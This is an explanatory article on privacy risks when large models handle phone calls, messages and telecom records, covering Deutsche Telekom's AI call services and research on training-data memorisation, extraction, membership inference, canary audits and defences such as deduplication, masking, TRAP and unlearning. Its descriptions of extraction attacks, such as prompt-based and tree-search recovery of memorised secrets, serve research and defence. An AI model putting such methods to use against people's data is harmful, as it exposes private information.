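# Privacy risks when large AI models process or memorise sensitive data in communication systems

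## Where large models handle private communications

Large AI models now summarise phone calls, translate between speakers, suggest the next words of an email, condense long message threads, answer customer-service lines and help engineers run communication networks. Each of these jobs requires the model to process what people say or write, or records of whom they contact, when and from where. Here, a communication system is any service that carries messages or calls between people or devices, such as telephony, email, messaging apps and mobile data networks.

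A large model is a neural network with very many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers train it on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. A large language model handles text. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Large AI Models for Future Communications*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe large models as having hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and include models for images and mixed media as well as text. Companies use the term more loosely, and smaller models raise the same kinds of privacy questions.

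### What happens to data inside a model

During training, a developer runs large amounts of text through the network and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The parameters can retain traces of particular passages, sometimes exactly enough for the model to output them again, even though training does not store the text as text. Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training data in a way that lets someone reproduce or detect the data later.

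Fine-tuning adapts a general model to a particular job through a further, usually much shorter, round of training on narrower data. For a telecom operator, that data may be its own customers' words. *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* (Bose and Adyapak, 2026) mentions call-centre transcripts among the material that developers use to build telecom models.

A prompt is the input a user or program supplies to get an output, such as a question, an email draft or the transcript of a call. Unlike training, processing a prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the prompt is not stored in the model itself. However, whoever runs the service can log prompts and answers, and can later train on the logs.

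Some assistants also keep "memories" between sessions. The software saves a short note, for instance that the user's mother lives in Bonn, in an ordinary database and adds it to later prompts. These notes have little to do with memorisation, which stores information in the model's trained parameters. An operator can delete a note quickly, which is much easier than removing a fact from the parameters.

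### Content, metadata and subscriber records

Content is what people say, write or show in a communication. Metadata is everything else about it, such as who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. Subscriber records are the details a customer gave to get a contract: name, address, date of birth, bank details and sometimes an identity document number.

Deutsche Telekom, the German operator whose services supply most of the examples below, has separate rules for message content, subscriber records and metadata. Its privacy notice for German landline and mobile contracts, *Datenschutzhinweise der Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2026), promises to store message content only where the customer has ordered a service that needs it, such as a voicemail box. Subscriber records stay in its service systems for up to twelve months after the contract ends, and longer in restricted archives. The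 rules for metadata, which the company calls "traffic data", are the most complicated. According to Deutsche Telekom's *What traffic data do we store?*, this data covers the time and length of a call, the number dialled and, for mobiles, the radio cell (the area one antenna serves). Telekom keeps what it needs for billing for 80 days after sending the bill and deletes the rest within seven days. It can keep records of calls on other operators' networks, typically from abroad, for six months.

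Call records can reveal private facts even without the content of the calls. For example, anyone who sees a call to a cancer clinic, followed within the hour by calls to two siblings, can guess that someone in the family has cancer. Attribute inference means deducing a private fact from data that does not state it.

Removing names from telecom data protects privacy less than one would hope. Bose and Adyapak, who both work for the network equipment maker Ericsson, argue in their survey that telecom data is riskier than the data of other industries. A medical file grows when the patient sees a doctor, whereas a network record, which they call "continuous and behaviorally complete", grows more or less whenever the phone is on. They add that telecom logs combine movement and contacts in a way that bank records do not, and conclude that this combination raises the risk of re-identification and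 makes anonymisation "brittle over time".

A mobile customer's log with the name removed still lists the radio cells the phone used, including one where the phone is at night and another where it is during working hours. A colleague or neighbour may need nothing more to pick out the right log, and each further week of data leaves fewer people who fit. The contrast with banking is slightly overstated, since card payments also show where somebody was and when, though not whom that person talks to. The survey makes a plausible case for why telecom data should be hard to anonymise, but it contains no measurements of its own, so experiments are needed to establish how hard it is in practice.

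The case also depends on the form in which the data leaves the operator. Deutsche Telekom produces movement statistics from its mobile network under the name Motionlogic to estimate traffic flows, and adds three attributes from customers' contracts: age in ten-year bands, gender and the first four digits of the postcode. The company maintains that nobody can trace these figures back to an individual, and lets customers object to the use of the three attributes. Counts of many people moving between districts are much safer than individual logs without names. The Ericsson argument applies mainly to individual logs, which are also what an operator would want for a model that detects fraud or analyses customers one by one. For such call records, Bose and Adyapak name memorisation of contacts and movement patterns as the primary risk. For customer chats and support tickets, they name wrong or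 biased answers, although they warn elsewhere in the survey about models fine-tuned on this material.

### One phone call through Telekom's network

At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026, Deutsche Telekom announced the Magenta AI Call Assistant, which puts a large model into an ordinary phone call. Suppose a Telekom customer in Cologne uses it while talking to a friend.

The customer has to opt in beforehand and agree to terms of use, but the friend does not. Heise online's *Mobile World Congress* explains that the call must start from Telekom's network, though the friend can be with a competitor such as Vodafone.

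The assistant starts when somebody says "Hey Magenta". Until then, according to Fulde in the company's own announcement, *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network*, "no conversation content is stored or analyzed". This cannot be literally true, since software has to examine the sound to detect the phrase. A smart speaker does this on the device. Here the detector presumably runs in the network, because ElevenLabs, the voice AI company that built the assistant with Telekom, advertises that it works even on old landline telephones, which cannot run such software. The promise probably means that the detector discards the audio it processes and that nothing else stores or examines the audio before the phrase is spoken.

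Detectors also make mistakes. Telekom's Austrian subsidiary, Magenta Telekom, sells a separate voice control for the home. The device stops an accidental recording after five seconds if it has recognised no command, according to the company's *Datenschutzbestimmungen Telekom Sprachsteuerung*. People on a phone call would at least be able to notice a false start, because Telekom undertakes to notify everyone on the line when the assistant is active.

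Once active, the assistant has to turn speech into text and pass it to a model that produces a translation, an answer or a summary. If the speakers need to hear the result, it also has to turn that text back into speech. Deutsche Telekom's *Reinventing the Call Experience*, a factsheet for the congress, credits the customer-facing technology to ElevenLabs and the network integration to Radisys, a telecom software firm. ElevenLabs describes its voice agents as embedded in Telekom's own infrastructure. This suggests the audio stays there, but the launch material does not specify whether any of it reaches ElevenLabs' servers.

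The assistant may also share data with others when it acts on what it has processed. Telekom eventually wants it to book restaurants, travel and doctor's appointments during a call, which would give data to the restaurant or surgery. According to the factsheet, the assistant will also detect deepfakes, or computer-generated fake voices. Detection would be most useful if it ran before anyone became suspicious, but that would be hard to reconcile with the rule that nothing happens before activation.

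After the call, the customer finds a summary in Telekom's app that includes the friend's side of the conversation. Neither the announcement nor the factsheet specifies how long Telekom keeps the transcript or the summary. In July 2026, trade journalist de Looper's article *Deutsche Telekom’s OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production* still listed retention, reuse for improving models and how consent is obtained as open questions.

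It is safer to treat the consumer service as announced and demonstrated than as live, because it is unclear whether anyone has yet made such a call outside a demonstration. Telekom promised the assistant to customers in Germany first, "starting this year". In the spring, heise online's *Telekom and ElevenLabs* reported that the date and price were unknown and that the assistant was not ready for testing. Deutsche Telekom's sign-up page, *A New Era of Voice*, listed it as "coming soon" shortly before 11 June. De Looper's article treats the assistant as part of a working deployment but gives no launch date, and the success rate it reports, about 50% of issues resolved without a human, is for customer-service lines rather than calls between friends. In October, *AI παντού λέει η Deutsche Telekom* (Koumpouras, 2026) reported that Greece should get the assistant at the end of 2026.

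### The business version

Deutsche Telekom (2026) announced a related service for small and medium-sized firms, Voice AI Notes Mobile, in September and has included it in two business tariffs since 5 October. It only takes notes. When the user says "Hey Magenta" or dials #24, a recorded or synthetic voice tells everyone on the call about the note-taking. The system records the conversation, transcribes it and produces a summary with participants, main points, agreed tasks and appointments. The summary arrives by RCS, the successor to SMS.

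Telekom says it uses Mistral Small 4, a language model from the French company Mistral AI, and runs it in its own T Cloud, in European data centres. A product from the technology firm AudioCodes links the phone network to the AI services. Daws (2026) reported in *Deutsche Telekom deploys AudioCodes VoiceAI Connect for AI call notes* that AudioCodes confirmed the arrangement in October. Telekom deletes the recording, transcript and summary once it has sent the summary, and promises not to train models on them.

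These commitments are stronger than the ones Telekom published for the consumer assistant, although they are still the company's description of its own system. They also don't cover the copy of the summary on the user's phone, which the user can keep or forward. From 2027 an add-on, Voice AI Actions, is due to send call notes to customers' calendars, ticketing tools and sales databases, each with its own readers and deletion practices. The other person on the call has heard an announcement and can hang up, but it is for the courts to decide whether staying on the line amounts to consent.

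Companies other than Telekom are also building AI into phone networks. De Looper (2026) reported in *Telefónica embeds AI into voice services in Spain* that Telefónica was adding transcription, summaries and AI agents to its Spanish business voice network. According to Hüber in *Im Mobilfunknetz*, Vodafone and Ericsson have tested live translation inside a mobile network.

Outside phone calls the pattern is similar:

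- Email services offer to finish a sentence while the user types, for which a model must process the unsent draft and often the message it answers.
- Messaging apps, WhatsApp among them, offer summaries of unread messages, most of which other people wrote.
- In customer service, Telekom is replacing phone menus with AI agents. Its chief AI officer, Kartik Sheth, told a conference in Amsterdam in September that the proportion of enquiries settled without any human involvement was rising by a point or two each month, as Dina (2026), in *'It's goosebumps'*, reported.
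- In network management, Telekom's AI systems resolved about 70% of incidents automatically in 2024, by de Looper's account, and language-model agents in the industry increasingly summarise the logs that such work produces.

### Three routes to harm

Private data can escape from services like these by three routes, and they call for different defences.

One risk is that the model retains data from its training. If an operator fine-tunes a model on call-centre transcripts and the model memorises some of them, a stranger with the right prompt may be able to retrieve a customer's words, which is called extraction. Even without recovering any text, an attacker may be able to work out that a given record was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it can be damaging if the training data consisted of, say, complaints about unpaid bills. Telekom's promise not to train on business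 calls prevents both attacks for those calls, as long as the company keeps it.

That promise does not stop a model from repeating what it receives in a prompt or drawing inferences from it. A call summary is meant to repeat what was said, but it causes harm when it reaches the wrong reader or includes a conclusion that nobody on the call stated, such as an illness or a pregnancy. Saved "memories" carry the same risks because the software adds them to later prompts, perhaps months afterwards and in a conversation about something else. Deleting the material quickly limits how often this can happen.

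Data can also leak between device, network and model. In the call from Cologne, the friend's voice travels from a handset through one or two operators' networks to speech recognition, then as text to a model, and finally as a summary to an app. At every hand-over, somebody can intercept the data, log it or send it to the wrong place. End-to-end encryption, the usual protection for messages, lets only the sender and intended recipients read them, so the service provider cannot. But a model in the network cannot translate a call that it receives only in encrypted form. An assistant that runs in the network therefore works only if the network has access to the conversation, as it always has in ordinary telephony.

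The same prompt can pose a privacy risk by more than one route. Storing it in a service's logs creates one risk, and if the service later trains a model on those logs, the model may also memorise the prompt.

### Two technical designs and a theory of privacy

Federated learning is an attempt to train a shared model without collecting the raw data. A server sends the current model to many phones, each phone trains it a little on the messages or typing it holds, and only the changed parameters go back. The server then averages them, giving more weight to phones with more data:

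$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ stands for the parameters that phone $k$ returns, $n_k$ for the number of training examples on that phone and $n$ for the total across all phones. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving. Bose and Adyapak recommend the method for subscriber profiles, though it requires heavy traffic between the devices and the server. The messages stay on the phone, but the phone sends out parameters computed from them, and attackers have tried to work backwards from those parameters to the messages.

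Semantic communication sends far less data than a conventional network, which tries to deliver every bit exactly as the sender's device produced it. A model at the sending end converts a message or picture into a compact representation of its meaning, and a model at the receiving end rebuilds something that means the same, though the wording or pixels may differ. Jiang and colleagues include semantic communication among the main research areas for large models in future mobile networks. The compact form can seem more private than it is, because an eavesdropper with a model similar to the receiver's may also be able to rebuild the message.

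The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, in 2004. Under this theory, privacy holds when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it, whether or not the information is secret. Judging a flow involves asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on. Suppose a woman tells her heating engineer on the phone that she will be in hospital next week and asks him to come on Friday instead. She has told him willingly, and the flow is appropriate. If an automatic summary then copies the hospital stay into a sales database, and a colleague reads it before calling to offer her a maintenance contract, the flow breaches the terms on which she shared the information, even though the summary is accurate and nobody has broken into any system.

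## Experiments on what models memorise from messages

Memorisation is the easiest of these risks to study by experiment, because a researcher can put an invented secret into the training data and then check whether the model reproduces it. Outsiders can rarely train models on a company's real messages, though, so most of the evidence comes from planted secrets, published email archives and models small enough for a university to train.

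### Why next-word training stores rare strings

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gave the real text a low probability:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits.

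Grammar and topic make most words of an email partly predictable, so the model can reduce its loss on them by learning patterns that also help with other emails. A randomly assigned nine-digit customer number has no such pattern. Until the model has stored the number, its best prediction gives each digit a one-in-ten chance, for a loss of about 3.3 bits per digit and 29.9 bits in all. Training can reduce this loss only by changing the parameters so that the preceding words make these particular digits more likely. The training objective favours this change in the same way as it favours learning grammar.

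*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on invented job applications. The model had to state each applicant's portal number, which a hidden rule computed from other details in the file. When the rule was simple, the model learned it within a few passes over the data and memorised almost nothing about individual applicants. When the rule was too complicated to learn, the model linked each number to the applicant's name and ID instead.

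Researchers look for memorisation with several tests that are easy to confuse. To test for verbatim memorisation, they give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether its continuation matches the original word for word. Because the tester already has the passage, this measures what the model has stored, which may be more than an outsider could recover. In extraction, an attacker tries to recover the text without having the passage. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether the model trained on it. Membership inference is often scored by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record the model did not train on. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

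### The Secret Sharer and Smart Compose

The standard method for measuring memorisation dates from 2018, when language models were far smaller than today's. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. When they typed the sentence as far as "078-", the network completed the number correctly. The network had only about 600,000 parameters. The researchers could still extract a planted secret after reducing each parameter to one byte, which made the network about a third the size of the compressed news text and so too small to hold a copy of all of it.

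They called an invented secret of this kind a canary, after the birds that miners took underground, and gave it a fixed format with a random blank, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. After training, they computed how likely the model made the sentence with each possible number in the blank and sorted the results. The canary's rank is its place in that list, with 1 for the likeliest. Its exposure is

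$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets. Nine digits allow a billion numbers, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9. For a canary at rank 1 the second term is zero, so its exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 19.9 bits, and an attacker who tries the numbers in the model's order needs 1,000 guesses, where blind guessing would take half a billion on average. A number that never appeared in training would typically land near the middle of the list, with an exposure of about 1.

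A canary can have the top rank and still not appear when somebody types the prompt. In the nine-digit experiment, the likeliest first digit was 0, although the planted number began with 2 and ranked first overall. The researchers therefore wrote a search that treats partly completed numbers as branches of a tree and always extends the likeliest one so far. It found the canary after about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Across many models, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimate comes from a fitted curve, so it can exceed the true maximum.)

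The most relevant experiment for messages tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users, so one user's suggestions could draw on everyone else's messages. The researchers added canaries to the training data, which were test phrases of five or seven random words with the middle one or three words as the secret. They inserted these between one and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion word sequences.

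The rarest canaries, at about one in a billion, showed no sign of memorisation. Exposure rose with the number of copies and reached about 10 at 10,000 copies, which makes the canary roughly 1,000 ($2^{10}$) times more likely than a random phrase of the same form. That was still far too low for extraction. If the vocabulary has 20,000 words, three secret words have eight trillion possible combinations (about 43 bits), so an exposure of 10 leaves about eight billion phrases ahead of the canary.

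This is good evidence that Smart Compose did not memorise one-off phrases. But it covers only one model of an older type, and nobody outside Google can repeat the test on the same private emails. The result also depended on the enormous size of the training corpus. When the same researchers trained a translation model on 100,000 pairs of English and Vietnamese sentences, a canary inserted once became 1,000 times more likely than chance, and a canary inserted four times was completely memorised.

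The researchers also looked for secrets that nobody had planted. After the US energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a federal regulator published several hundred thousand of its employees' emails, some of which contained credit card and social security numbers. The researchers trained several small models, each on one employee's emails. Within a few hours, they extracted three of the ten secrets they tested. They knew what format to look for and ran the search on their own machines, so a remote attacker would need longer.

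In a test on a small part of the financial news, exposure peaked at the same point as performance on unseen text. Stopping before the model overfitted, that is, before further training made it worse on new text, would therefore not have prevented memorisation. Other standard remedies for overfitting did not prevent extraction either. Differential privacy did, but it reduced the model's accuracy.

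### Large models and real identifiers

Later researchers tried extraction on much larger models. According to Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, they used only prompts to extract contact details from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2021 and training text from a production chat model in 2023. According to the survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023), GPT-2 could reproduce passages of more than 1,000 words. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, could complete at least 1% of its training data from the opening words.

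A more recent experiment on real identifiers used Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) found 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify internet devices) in that text and checked each by hand. They then gave the models up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each one. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced nearly a fifth of the email addresses but only 3 to 5% of the phone numbers.

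Some correct completions of personal data may be guesses. If the preceding text mentions Anna Schmidt, a model can arrive at anna.schmidt@gmail.com without having stored it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 32 languages by measuring how much of each identifier appeared in the prompt. The largest model recovered about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. The average overlap with the prompt was 0.90 for the recovered addresses and 0.50 for the rest. When the researchers counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. The models could also complete addresses that were not in their training data.

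Luo and colleagues' filter is strict, since it also discards any address that the model did memorise but that resembles its owner's name. Their objection is still strong, and Subramani and colleagues did not control for such hints, so it is safer to read the 13.6% as an upper estimate for those identifiers. Both experiments concern the initial, broad training on web text. Luo and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning, the stage where an operator's own customer data would usually be used.

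### Copies, corpus size and order

When a model repeats a passage, it is hard to tell whether the passage was easy to guess or appeared many times in the training data. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations by training models in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary English web text, and the other on the same text with invented biographies, chats, book passages and other material inserted. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The main models had one or eight billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

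Repetition had a large effect. In the biggest model trained on the larger corpus, the best membership inference attack on the biographies scored 0.57 when a biography had appeared once, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.69 at four copies, 0.90 at sixteen and 1.0 at sixty-four. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and the larger models memorised passages after fewer copies than the smaller ones.

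Memorisation also depended on when the inserted text appeared in training. The finished model no longer reproduced text that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early.

Attackers also did much better when they already knew more about the person. In the eight-billion-parameter model with the smaller corpus, an attacker who had most of a biography could fill in the missing details with close to 100% accuracy after the model had trained on sixteen copies of it. Success fell sharply when the attacker had only a name. This matters for phone calls because a relative or former partner may know most of the facts in a customer's file and want only the new address.

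The chats are the part of HUBBLE closest to private messaging. The researchers took conversations in which each speaker played a character with particular traits, and gave the speakers random usernames. Given a username, the models picked the right character from ten barely more often than chance. They did better at picking the username from a description of the character, with a best result of 34% for chats repeated 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. This suggests that models can learn the link between a person and what they talk about, although it took far more repetition than most real conversations get.

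### Fine-tuning on private text

A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages cannot mix in much other data, because the purpose is to train on those messages. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured how much a model memorises from several kinds of text. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model in a single pass over a million short sequences of each kind. They then gave it the first 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly, excluding any it could reproduce before fine-tuning. The rate was 4.59% for the Enron emails and 4.09% for people's conversations with chatbots, but only 0.015% for general web text.

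Much of the 300-fold difference between emails and web text seems to come from text that emails and chats repeat, such as legal disclaimers, forwarded passages and standard templates. The test counted fifty tokens of a harmless company disclaimer the same as fifty tokens about someone's divorce. An attacker would also need the true beginning of the message. The rates show that message archives are unusually easy to memorise, but they do not measure the proportion of private facts at risk.

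Model size has a less consistent effect after fine-tuning than in HUBBLE. Borkar and colleagues compared models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that the memorisation rate grew with size to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the text, so doubling the size raised the rate by roughly 30 to 80%. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect when they stopped each run at its lowest validation loss, the loss on text held back from training. They caution that claims about size mean little without the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the stopping rule.

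Their other results were clearer. Fine-tuning on fewer examples increased memorisation, and so did a higher learning rate. Memorisation kept rising after validation loss reached its minimum, then levelled off at about ten times that amount of training. Stopping at the minimum prevented much of the memorisation but left some, particularly of rare details. This is more encouraging than the result in *The Secret Sharer*, but it leads to the same practical conclusion, that early stopping is not enough.

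The remaining risk falls on unusual records. In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed about twenty applicants' random "favourite numbers" into 2,000 ordinary training examples. The model memorised these numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the twenty examples alone. The ordinary examples kept lowering the overall validation loss, so training continued, and each further pass exposed the model to the random numbers again. A call-centre archive could easily have a similar mix, with thousands of routine calls about routers and a few in which someone mentions a stalker or an illness.

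The link between repetition and memorisation is less clear in hospital records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries. The input included patients' names, although the task, writing a follow-up plan, did not require them. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it, and frequent names in page headers were hardly memorised at all. However, the researchers counted a hit whenever the model produced any name from the archive. The one-billion-parameter model had 9,638 such hits before fine-tuning and 11,754 afterwards. Most of the hits must therefore be common names that the model could guess, which may weaken the measured link with frequency.

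Language may also affect leakage, but the evidence conflicts. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned models on medical sentences in four languages and prompted them with five words at a time. They extracted more than 8,000 distinct passages in Italian and over 6,000 in Spanish, compared with about 1,200 in French and fewer than 1,000 in English. They attribute the differences to properties of the languages, such as how repetitive they are, but each language had its own pretrained model, which may account for the differences instead. Szep and colleagues avoided this problem by training one model on synthetic financial text in seven languages together. In that model, English and Spanish leaked most and Italian, German and Swedish leaked least, but the gaps were typically only two to four percentage points. On this evidence, a German operator cannot assume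 that its customers' language protects them or puts them at special risk.

### How the design of a canary changes the result

Many developers still use canaries, including Google, which used them to evaluate its PaLM 2 model. In October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that seemingly minor choices in planting canaries can reverse a test's conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to sort customers' questions to a bank by topic. Each canary added an invented customer name and a four-digit reference, and the model had to repeat both in its answer.

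In one version, the customer's question contained the reference number. In another, the question had the word "redacted" in its place, so the number appeared only in the answer that the model had to learn. The researchers then tested all the models with the number hidden. The median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances in the first version, but reached the maximum of 13.3 after only 16 in the second. A model gains little by storing a number it can copy from the question, but if the number is missing there, the model has to associate it with the customer's name.

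This could reassure a firm that wants to train a model to summarise calls, since the numbers in a summary normally come from the transcript. The reassurance holds only if the training loss covers the summary alone, as it covered only the answers in this experiment. If a developer trains on the transcripts themselves, the model has to predict every number in them.

A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. When every canary appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.36. When the training data also included canaries with more copies, the median for those appearing four times rose to the maximum. One possible explanation is that the model learns from the frequent canaries to associate names with codes in general, which helps it with the rare ones. Wei and colleagues found little interference in HUBBLE, but they compared different kinds of inserted text,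 which made up less than 0.1% of a very large corpus.

The results on timing were the hardest to reduce to a simple rule. The table gives the median exposure of canaries that appeared eight times in the banking data, with a maximum of 13.3.

| Position of the eight copies | Constant learning rate | Declining learning rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
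| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

Late copies left the strongest trace when the learning rate was constant, in line with HUBBLE, but early copies did when the rate declined towards the end of training, as many developers prefer. The advice to place sensitive data early is therefore unsafe for fine-tuning unless the developer has checked it against the learning rate schedule.

Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their evidence "does not directly calibrate extraction risk for natural private records". They recommend repeating an audit with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and under different timings. Without these repeats, a company could learn little about its real data from a low exposure in one test. The same caution applies to the earlier Smart Compose test, which used random words in place of what people actually write in emails.

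### Removing duplicates and masking identifiers

Deleting repeated text is the obvious first defence. The HUBBLE results suggest that going from sixteen copies of a biography to one would reduce the best membership attack's score from 0.90 to 0.57. But deduplication software looks for identical or nearly identical text, and when Wei and colleagues replaced the repeated biographies with paraphrases, the model still learned the personal details. For biographies with many versions, an attacker with only a name did better against the larger model than after exact repetition. People on the phone rarely explain a problem twice in the same words, so a customer who calls five times about the same debt may leave five paraphrases.

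Deduplication also does not help with a secret that occurs only once in a small archive. Carlini and colleagues inserted a nine-digit number into their news text once, and the model memorised it completely because training went through the text repeatedly.

Borkar and colleagues tried a more selective approach. They trained software to predict, from the model's behaviour before fine-tuning, which sequences it would memorise. They then removed the 10% with the highest predicted risk and fine-tuned again. This eliminated verbatim memorisation of web text and books. For chatbot conversations, the material most like private messages, it only reduced the rate from 4.87% to 2.90%, while removing a random 10% reduced it to 4.54%.

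Masking replaces names, numbers and addresses with a neutral marker before training, so developers must first find them. Subramani and colleagues improved the search rules that developers use on very large corpora and applied them to Pythia's training text. The rules flagged about 1.28 million US phone numbers, but only about 278,000 were real, judging by a hand-checked sample. The rest were part numbers and other strings of digits. About three quarters of the flagged email addresses were real. The researchers checked only what the rules had flagged, so they don't know how many identifiers the rules missed, and these matter more for privacy than false matches. Names are even harder to find because they follow no fixed format.

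Incomplete masking could even increase memorisation. If masking software removes a customer's number from a call transcript but misses it in the summary, the example used to train a call summariser has the same form as the "redacted" canaries, which the model memorised fastest. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, but developers can guard against it by masking both texts together and checking that they match.

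### Penalties during training and unlearning afterwards

Masking requires a list of what is sensitive. To avoid needing one, Carlini and colleagues trained two models on separate parts of the data and removed sentences that one model predicted much better than the other. This method missed some secrets and could not work for those that occurred in both parts.

TRAP uses a similar comparison, but to change the training instead of deleting text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the data into halves and first train a reference model on one of them. While the second model trains on the other half, they calculate for each token how much likelier it is under the new model than under the reference:

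$$A_t = \log p_{\text{new}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Patterns that occur in both halves raise both probabilities, so their effects largely cancel out, whereas a phone number that occurs only in the second half raises only the first probability. When $A_t$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, training adds a penalty of $w(A_t - \epsilon)$ to the loss. When $w = 1$, the penalty exactly cancels the pressure to make the token more likely, and a higher weight lowers its probability.

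The researchers compared TRAP with more than a dozen alternatives on student essays containing personal details and on medical cases with invented patient IDs. TRAP reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. Standard remedies for overfitting barely helped, and differential privacy eliminated most of the benefit of fine-tuning. TRAP also removed most of the memorisation of the twenty random numbers hidden in the job applications.

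The results are impressive, but the finished model is trained on only half the data, and the researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. The method also assumes that each person's sensitive details appear in only one half. In a message archive, a phone number may appear in conversations with several people. A random split would then put it in both halves, and the penalty would not apply to it. To avoid this, an operator would have to group the records by person and by contact before splitting them, which may be difficult in a densely connected network.

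Unlearning means trying to remove information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on their largest HUBBLE model, using passages that had appeared 256 times in its training data. The goal was to erase half of these passages while preserving the other half, and no method succeeded. All three weakened the model's memory of the passages to be erased, but also damaged its memory of the similar passages to be kept. The 256 copies made this a hard test, but it resembles the situation of an operator that has to delete one customer's calls and keep everyone else's.

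Szep and colleagues report better results with UnDial, an unlearning method, and with preference training, which trains the model to favour text with the personal details masked. Both balanced privacy and performance more reliably than differential privacy, which was unstable to train but reduced one measure of leakage by more than 60% on the discharge summaries. However, they applied UnDial to one set of names and tested it on another, so they measured whether a model can become less likely to output names in general. That is useful to an operator, but it is different from erasing a particular patient's details.

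### Call transcripts and call records

A limited search of the research literature found no public experiment that trained a model on a telecom operator's call transcripts or call records and then tested what it had memorised. Operators may have run such tests privately. The closest public substitutes for such data are the Enron emails, chatbot conversations, the invented characters in HUBBLE and the questions to a bank.

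Call transcripts differ from all of these because people correct themselves, spell out names and read numbers aloud in groups, and speech recognition may write the same number differently each time. Transcripts also contain scripted greetings and legal notices. A canary with a neatly formatted four-digit code reproduces none of these features. The variation could make models less likely to memorise transcripts word for word, but the HUBBLE paraphrases suggest that they may still memorise the facts. The scripted text would raise the measured memorisation rate without revealing anything private.

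The exposure formula is even harder to apply to call records, because it requires a secret in a known format and a list of equally plausible alternatives. A single record with a time, a number and a radio cell may be harmless, while forty together can reveal a weekly visit to a clinic. A canary made of one string cannot measure whether a model has memorised such a pattern, the risk that most concerns Bose and Adyapak. A suitable test would plant records of invented subscribers with months of consistent habits, then try to recover those habits from the model, including any that no single record reveals.

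## What mathematical theory says about memorisation and how to limit it

The defences in the experiments above left some memorisation, made the model less accurate or relied on untested assumptions. For one kind of learning problem, there is a proof that a model cannot be accurate without memorising some data. Differential privacy, a separate mathematical theory, lets a developer limit how much a model reveals about any one record, but how useful that limit is depends on what the developer counts as a record.

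### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples and then has to label new ones. A telecom operator might use it to send customers' emails to the right department, with the department as the label. Feldman measures how far a model has memorised the label of example $i$ by training it with and without that example:

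$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{label } i \text{ correct} \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{label } i \text{ correct} \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

An email has a memorisation score close to 1 if the model gets it right only because it trained on that email. An ordinary email about a broken router scores close to 0, because the model can learn the same thing from hundreds of similar emails.

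The argument assumes that the data consists of many kinds of example, a few common and most rare, and that the learner has no advance information about how common each kind is. It also assumes that the learner cannot predict the right label for some kinds until it has trained on an example, which then helps it label others of the same kind.

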